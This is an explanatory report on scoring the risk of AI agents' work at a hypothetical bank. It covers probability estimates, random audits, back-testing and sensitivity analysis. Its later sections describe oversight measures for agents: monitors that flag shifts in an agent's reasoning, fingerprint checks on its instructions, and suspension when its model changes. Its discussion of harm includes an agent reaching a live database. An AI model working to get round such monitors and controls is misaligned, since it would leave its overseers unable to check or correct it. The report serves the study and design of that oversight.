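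An assessor starts by listing an AI system's features: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its means of acting on its surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect. For each one, the assessor imagines that feature at its highest plausible level, with the others unchanged, and asks what harm becomes possible. At the bank, this might mean asking what the coding agent could do if it had full access to the live database. The assessor then traces each path between the feature and the harm in both directions.

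Each harm gets a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a band of likelihood. Murray and colleagues, who review the framework in their methodology paper, report that the resulting table has ten levels and that the suggested formula for likelihood is:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The bands are wide, so the product can be very uncertain. Suppose an assessor puts the three probabilities at 1–10%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%. The product could be anywhere from one in 10 million to one in 10,000, although all three probabilities are unlikely to be at the same end of their bands. If the steps are independent and every part of each band is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, 90% of simulated results fall between about one in 2.1 million and one in 47,000, which is still a nearly 50-fold range.

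The framework's record of assumptions may be its most useful part for the bank. Assessors write down the evidence, reasoning and doubts behind each estimate, because one false assumption can invalidate the whole assessment. For the deletion script, they might write that the backup is complete and that the agent can't reach the live database. If either turns out to be false, the bank can tell which estimates to redo, which it couldn't do from a likelihood rating of 2 with no explanation.

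Wisakanto and colleagues accept that the framework's breadth may make their analysis of any one path shallower than a specialist's, and Murray and colleagues warn that it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. The categories overlap on purpose, so anyone adding up the risks has to avoid counting the same harm twice. The framework is designed for whole AI systems, and applying it to each of the bank's artifacts would be far too much work. The bank could use it once for each kind of agent, then borrow the bands and the record of assumptions for its few most dangerous scripts.

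### When to use numbers

In 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss how to sort advanced AI systems into risk tiers. The resulting paper, *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), recommends that risk managers estimate the probability and size of the harm where modelling is possible, and use systematic qualitative methods instead where the margin of error would be unacceptably large.

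They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numerical estimates because it has a long record of attacks made without AI to compare against, many victims report incidents, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones. At the other extreme, they say that damage to fundamental rights seems inherently hard to quantify. The severity of losing control of an AI system is also hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much.

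In the qualitative method, assessors choose a set of harmful scenarios in advance. A system that could bring about a whole scenario goes in the top tier, and one that could bring about only part of it goes in a lower tier. If assessors cannot use scenarios either, they set the tier by what the system is capable of doing. Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety margin for measurement error, with larger margins in higher tiers. If the bank's top tier started at an expected loss of £10,000 and its estimates could be three times too low, the bank would put anything with an estimated loss above about £3,300 in that tier.

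Wisakanto, Murray and others who developed the numerical methods helped write the memo, so it isn't an independent endorsement of them. It also doesn't specify what margin of error is too large. One sensible test is whether the two ends of the range lead to different decisions.

The earlier calculation for a $200 review used this test. Even a hundredfold range can pass it if the harm is large. When an error would cost $1 million, the review is worth $200 whether the chance of an error is 0.1% or 10%.

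### Is a rough probability always better than a rating?

The case for numerical estimates is strong. Murray and colleagues argue in the methodology paper that a prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to prove wrong, whereas a prediction of ten times more damage can be compared with what happens. Stating probabilities also lets people see where they disagree, since two engineers who both rate a likelihood as 2 may have very different probabilities in mind without ever realizing it.

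The opposing worry is that people trust a number more than the evidence behind it justifies. Littlewood and Strigini reported in 2011 that some practitioners they respect reject failure probabilities for design faults as infeasible and as a "dangerous temptation for self-delusion". Strigini wrote in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (2025) that expensive analyses claiming accidents are sufficiently improbable are "so often wrong".

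Very small probabilities deserve particular suspicion because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it rests on a false assumption and the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in 91,000, which is 11 times the stated figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong, so making its calculations more precise would barely improve the estimate.

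This is a good reason to state the uncertainty when quoting a probability of one in a million. It gives weaker support for using ratings, because a rating of 1 can rest on the same false assumption and gives the reader less to check. Littlewood and Strigini reply to the sceptics that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that probabilities are the natural way to state it.

But a rough probability isn't always better. Estimating one takes time, which the bank would waste on something as minor as a log message. The harm also has to be something people can define and count. And if an engineer simply translates a rating of 2 into "0.5%", the number appears to add information but doesn't.

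For the deletion script, the bank could write that the chance of a permanent loss is between one in 5,000 and one in 100, based on three engineers' separate estimates and assuming a complete backup. If that range is too wide to decide whether the script may run unattended, more discussion among the engineers is unlikely to narrow it much. Checking the backup or adding the holding area would help more, because either would reduce the risk.

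## How can a score be tested once it is in use?

The bank can test its score by inspecting a random sample of the artifacts it scored as safe and counting the serious faults. Without such a sample, almost any score will look good in the bank's records, because reviewers find most faults in the tier they inspect most closely.

### Why ordinary records flatter the score

Suppose the score doesn't predict faults, so the highest and lowest tiers have the same true fault rate of 5%. Reviewers inspect most of the highest tier and very little of the lowest, and they find every fault in what they inspect.

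| Tier | Artifacts | Serious faults | Inspected | Faults found | Faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1,000 | 50 | 800 | 40 | 10 |
| Lowest | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 2 | 48 |

Of the 42 faults the bank knows about, 40 came from the top tier. The score does no better than a coin toss, but a manager could easily conclude from these figures that it catches 95% of serious faults.

Comparing faults per inspection would expose the problem here, since reviewers found faults in 5% of the artifacts they inspected in each tier. But that comparison is fair only if they picked the 40 low-tier artifacts at random. In practice, people tend to open a low-tier artifact because something about it looked wrong, which makes the tier seem worse than it is.

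The US tax agency, the IRS, has a measure with a similar weakness. *Tax Enforcement*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, examines a system that helps the IRS choose which tax returns to audit. The main measure of its performance is the no-change rate, the share of audits that end without a correction. A low rate shows that the chosen returns were worth auditing, but not how many bad returns the system missed.

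Checking only the flagged records is common, according to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on labels assigned by AI. The worst losses can be among the cases whose outcomes are unknown. In a simulated example in *Hidden Tails* (2026), the average loss among the worst cases is 0.64 when calculated from the known outcomes and 0.78 when calculated from all outcomes.

### Random inspections of the lowest tier

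Suppose the lowest tier holds 10,000 artifacts. The bank picks 200 at random, and inspectors find serious faults in two. The estimated rate of serious faults is 2 ÷ 200 = 1%, or about 100 artifacts in the tier.

With so few faults, an exact method for calculating the 95% interval works better than the usual formula, which gives 1% plus or minus 1.4 percentage points and so includes negative fault rates. The exact lower limit is the fault rate at which the chance of finding two or more faults in 200 inspections is 2.5%, and the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of finding two or fewer is 2.5%. These limits are about 0.12% and 3.6%, so the tier could contain from about 12 to 360 faulty artifacts.

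That range is wide, but much better than no estimate. If the bank inspected 2,000 artifacts and found 20 faults, the interval would narrow to between 0.6% and 1.5%. Small audits often can't settle a question. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, for example, a pilot audit of 400 records that finds only four missed cases is inconclusive.

To estimate the fault rate across both tiers, the bank has to weight each inspected artifact by one divided by its chance of selection. Suppose reviewers also inspect all 500 artifacts in the top tier and find 20 faults. Each top-tier artifact had a 100% chance of selection, so it counts once. Each low-tier artifact had a 2% chance, so it counts 50 times:

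estimated faults = 20 × 1 + 2 × 50 = 120

The estimated 120 faults are 1.1% of the 10,500 artifacts. A plain average of the inspected artifacts gives 22 ÷ 700 = 3.1%, almost three times as high. The score seems to have some value, since the fault rate is 4% in the top tier and 1% in the lowest. But about 100 of the estimated 120 faults are in the lowest tier.

A plain average of the audited cases can put two options in the wrong order. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example of two options with true average outcomes of 0.5 and 0.625. If auditors check every case in the upper half of the scores but only 2% in the lower half, the plain averages are 0.74 and 0.26. Weighting corrects this as long as every case has a known, nonzero chance of selection. If the bank never inspects scripts that run at night, weighting cannot correct for their absence.

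The estimate also assumes that inspectors notice every fault. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught only 39% of hidden mistakes. If inspectors did the same, the observed rate of 1% would imply a true rate of about 2.6%. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026), which proposes a way to aim audits at the labels that matter most, also warns that expert checks can be wrong. Since each low-tier inspection represents 50 artifacts, it should be more thorough than a routine review.

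The IRS combines a score with random checks. GAO's *IRS Return Selection Process* (1999) describes a scoring system called DIF, which rates individual returns by how much an audit is likely to find. GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that auditors in a separate research programme reviewed about 47,000 randomly selected returns for 2001, because the last detailed study of taxpayers' compliance dated from the late 1980s. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race*, the programme's audits are thorough, whereas 85% of the roughly 626,000 individual audits closed in the 2022 fiscal year were done by post and typically covered only one or a few items.

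Random inspections are meant for measuring faults and are an inefficient way to catch them. A 2% sample catches at most about 2% of the faults in a tier. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses random auditing as a baseline for keeping the error rate below a limit. If the limit is 5%, this baseline must audit 95% of decisions. So the bank still needs the score to direct most of its reviews.

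### Scoring old incidents blind

The bank can also *back-test* the score, which means testing it on past artifacts without waiting for new faults. Raters score each artifact using only what was known before its release, and the bank then compares the scores with what happened afterward.

Suppose the bank mixes 30 artifacts that caused incidents with 270 that didn't, and removes anything written after release. The raters put 45 of the 300 in the top tier, including 18 of the 30 that caused incidents. The top tier then contains 60% of the artifacts that caused incidents but only 15% of all the artifacts, which is a good result.

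In this test, 18 of the 45 artifacts in the top tier (40%) were harmful, but that share won't hold in ordinary work. Harmful artifacts made up 10% of the test set. If only 1% of the bank's normal artifacts are harmful, about 6% of those the same score puts in the top tier would be harmful.

The raters mustn't know the outcomes, or they will see warning signs that nobody saw at the time. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) shows how easily hindsight can affect a rating. Its model uses five levels to rate how well firms control employees' use of personal AI accounts. Bello and Hastings compare the model with a pattern in healthcare and four incidents, including the 2023 leak at Samsung, when engineers put confidential code into ChatGPT. They place Samsung at one of the two lowest levels and cite its ban on the tool as evidence, but Samsung imposed the ban after the leak.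 They acknowledge that the exercise is retrospective and don't claim that the model would have prevented anything.

Back-testing also depends on which incidents the bank found. If reviewers have mostly looked at work that resembles today's top tier, most known incidents will come from that kind of work. Adding faults found in random inspections makes the test fairer. The bank needs to set the weights before running the test, because a score adjusted to fit 30 incidents should do well on those 30 whether or not it works on others.

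### Changing the weights and thresholds

A *sensitivity analysis* recalculates a score under different assumptions to show which results change. The bank could raise and lower each weight by 25%, move each threshold by one point, and list the artifacts that change tier. If only 2% of artifacts change tier, the exact weights matter little, but if 40% do, the tiers largely reflect the judgment of whoever chose the weights.

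Huang and colleagues ran such a test on their security score for AI projects by changing how the score combines related safeguards. Under their normal rule, five open-source projects scored from 198 to 324, where a higher score is worse. Under a more lenient rule, the projects kept the same order. Under a strict rule, which relies on the weakest relevant safeguard, all five scored 324, the highest possible score, and strengthening some of the safeguards didn't change any project's score. A security team therefore couldn't use the strict rule to decide which project to fix first.

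The analysis by Bello and Hastings is a good example of a result that is easy to misread. Their model includes a "framework gap", the share of the protection in existing AI governance frameworks that a firm can't enforce on personal accounts:

gap = starting gap × (1 − 0.9 × share of technical controls in use)

The starting gap depends on how much of the frameworks' protection still works when employees own the accounts. Bello and Hastings assume 25%, which gives a starting gap of about 0.77. They then try values from 15% to 40%, along with different weights for an overall governance score. The gap at three of the five levels was:

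| Level | Technical controls in use | Lowest gap | Highest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a ban only | 0 of 7 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| 3: basic technical controls | 3 of 7 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 5: all controls, continuous monitoring | 7 of 7 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The gap fell and the governance score rose from each level to the next under every set of values tested. The direction of the result therefore doesn't depend on those particular guesses, but some decisions do. For example, if a firm required a gap below 0.5, level 3 would pass under some assumptions and fail under others.

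Changing the starting gap doesn't prove that the controls work. Each extra control shrinks the gap by definition in the formula, so a different starting gap could never reverse the trend. Bello and Hastings acknowledge this and call the result "structural". The more important guess is the 0.9, which they kept fixed. If employees avoided every control by using their own phones, the right number would be 0 and the gap would stay at 0.77 on all five levels. Only data on actual leaks could show which number is closer to the truth. As a next step, Bello and Hastings propose a laboratory test that would measure leaks in a simulated company.

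### Is the score better than impact alone?

A score with five ratings takes more work to produce than a single rating, so it should help reviewers find more serious faults in the same number of reviews. The fairest comparison is between the 500 artifacts in the top tier and the 500 with the highest impact ratings, with ties broken at random.

Suppose 300 artifacts are on both lists. The other 200 high-impact artifacts are in the lowest tier, where a 2% random inspection would cover only about four of them. The bank should inspect all 200 for this test. If it skipped them, their faults would go uncounted, which would unfairly favor the full score.

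Suppose the 300 artifacts selected by both methods contain 14 faults, the 200 selected only by the full score contain 6, and the 200 selected only by impact contain 7. Selecting by the full score finds 20 faults, and selecting by impact alone finds 21. That difference is far too small to show that impact is better, but the bank has no evidence that the other four ratings are worth collecting. The bank should also compare the damage the faults could do, since one lost database matters more than several confusing messages.

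Adding more factors to a score can create other problems. England's hospital regulator once used a tool that combined hundreds of weighted indicators into risk scores. *Wisdom of patients* reports that the tool faced heavy criticism for its complexity and for the quality and timeliness of its information.

### Do the extra controls reduce harm?

Even if the score ranks artifacts perfectly, the controls in the top tier may do little good. To test them, the bank could apply those controls to a random half of the artifacts just below the top tier, then compare what happens to the two halves. It shouldn't run the test by removing controls from something as dangerous as the deletion script.

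The bank has to count harm after release in the same way for both groups. If it counts faults found during review, the group with more reviewers will look worse even when the extra review is working.

Such experiments need many artifacts. If 2% of artifacts normally cause an incident and the stricter controls cut that to 1%, the bank needs about 2,300 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That may be feasible for routine code changes but not for credit thresholds. For rare work, the bank could measure an earlier step instead, such as how many planted faults each set of controls catches.

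A fall in the score cannot replace this experiment. Huang and colleagues copied two open-source projects and added an automatic list of software components and an automatic security scan to each. In each project, one of 54 attack techniques moved to the lowest feasibility rating. This is evidence that the score responds to real engineering work, but the researchers didn't measure whether attacks became less successful. They say their framework doesn't predict incident rates.

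### When to score again

Different changes affect different ratings:

- A new AI model affects the likelihood and uncertainty ratings of the agent's future artifacts. Finished artifacts stay the same.
- A new tool or permission can raise the agent's autonomy or the harm its work can do.
- A new use can raise the criticality and impact of an existing artifact, as when the payments team began to read the exchange-rate file.

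Automatic checks can catch many of these changes. *Recursive Governance* suspends an agent when its model version changes and requires new tests before it can resume, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. It also compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's standing instructions with the approved version. For the top tier, it recommends checking the instructions every time the agent runs and the model version every hour. For the lowest tier, it recommends doing both checks weekly. *CORTEX* similarly suggests rescoring a system after retraining.

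Dutta and Moharir tested a tool that compares two versions of an agent's declared settings. They made 33 changes to the declarations, such as adding tools, widening permissions and removing approval steps, and the tool identified all 33 correctly. However, if an engineer gives an agent a new password without updating its declaration, the tool can't detect the change.

The scoring rules also need regular review, even if nobody has noticed a change. GAO found that some risk scores in the IRS system for tax credits had not changed since 2001. After any important change, the bank should keep the new inspection results separate from the old ones until it has enough new results to compare the two sets.

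### From judged weights to fitted ones

The random inspections gradually give the bank the data it needs to fit a model. For each artifact, the bank should store every rating, the total, the version of the rules, the chance of selection and the outcome. It can then fit a logistic regression, using the same selection weights as the fault estimate, and compare it with the old score on later artifacts.

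If the bank inspects 200 low-tier artifacts a month and 1% have serious faults, it will find about 24 in a year. That is too few to fit weights for many factors, so at first the bank could keep the judged weights and use the data only to attach rough probabilities to the total scores. Later, it could adjust the weights to fit the data, making small changes while faults are few and larger ones as evidence builds up. It should replace the judged weights completely only if the fitted model catches more harm with the same number of reviews.

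Ordinary reviews produce far more outcomes than random inspections, but they cover the artifacts that the old score selected. The IRS and its inspector general disagreed about a similar choice in TIGTA's *Improvements in Return Scoring and Resource Allocation* (2019). The IRS defended its DIF models by pointing to its research programme, while the inspector general said the IRS should also use examination results to improve them. Both kinds of evidence are useful, and the bank can combine them if it knows each artifact's chance of selection. It should not treat the reviewed artifacts as a random sample.

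A biased sample can affect the test as well as the model. *A note on efficient audit sample selection* (2021) describes a model for recognising cybercrime that its developers trained and tested on cases found by keyword search. A good result on those cases doesn't show that the model recognises cybercrime described in other words. For the same reason, the bank should continue its random inspections after it adopts a fitted model. Otherwise the model will be trained mainly on artifacts that it selected.

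### Has any agent score passed?

No published agent score seems to have passed a test against harm in real use. The available evidence for agent scores and some closely related ones is more limited:

| Source | What it rates | Test | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Recursive Governance* | Agents | 17 invented agents with synthetic data | Simulation |
| Dutta and Moharir | Agents | 13 real open-source agents, two scoring formulas | Documented settings, no outcomes |
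| *CORTEX* | Types of AI failure | Random variation of assumed inputs | Simulation, with categories based on real incidents |
| Bello and Hastings | Control of personal AI accounts | Varied assumptions, five cases examined afterwards | Calculation and illustrative cases |
| Huang and colleagues | Security of AI projects | Real safeguards added to copies of two projects | Real engineering changes, no data on harm |

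In the simulation in *Recursive Governance*, the researchers created large, artificial shifts in the reasoning of seven agents. The monitor flagged all seven and none of the ten others. This shows that the monitor can detect a big change in synthetic data, but it doesn't test whether agents with higher risk scores cause more harm.

Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 real agents with a second formula and found a rank correlation of 0.73 with the first, where 1 would mean the same order. However, the two formulas gave the same risk label to only six of the 13 agents (46%), so an agent's label can depend on which formula a firm chooses. Both formulas could also produce the same wrong order, just as two raters could.

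*CORTEX* has a more direct link to harm, since it draws on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. But the score was built partly from those incidents, so it can't be tested independently against them. Its developers acknowledge that incident databases underreport incidents and that the impact ratings still rely heavily on expert judgement.

The existing field evidence is for fitted models of narrower risks, such as Meta's model of code changes. Dutta and Moharir say their own score's thresholds still need evidence from deployed agents.
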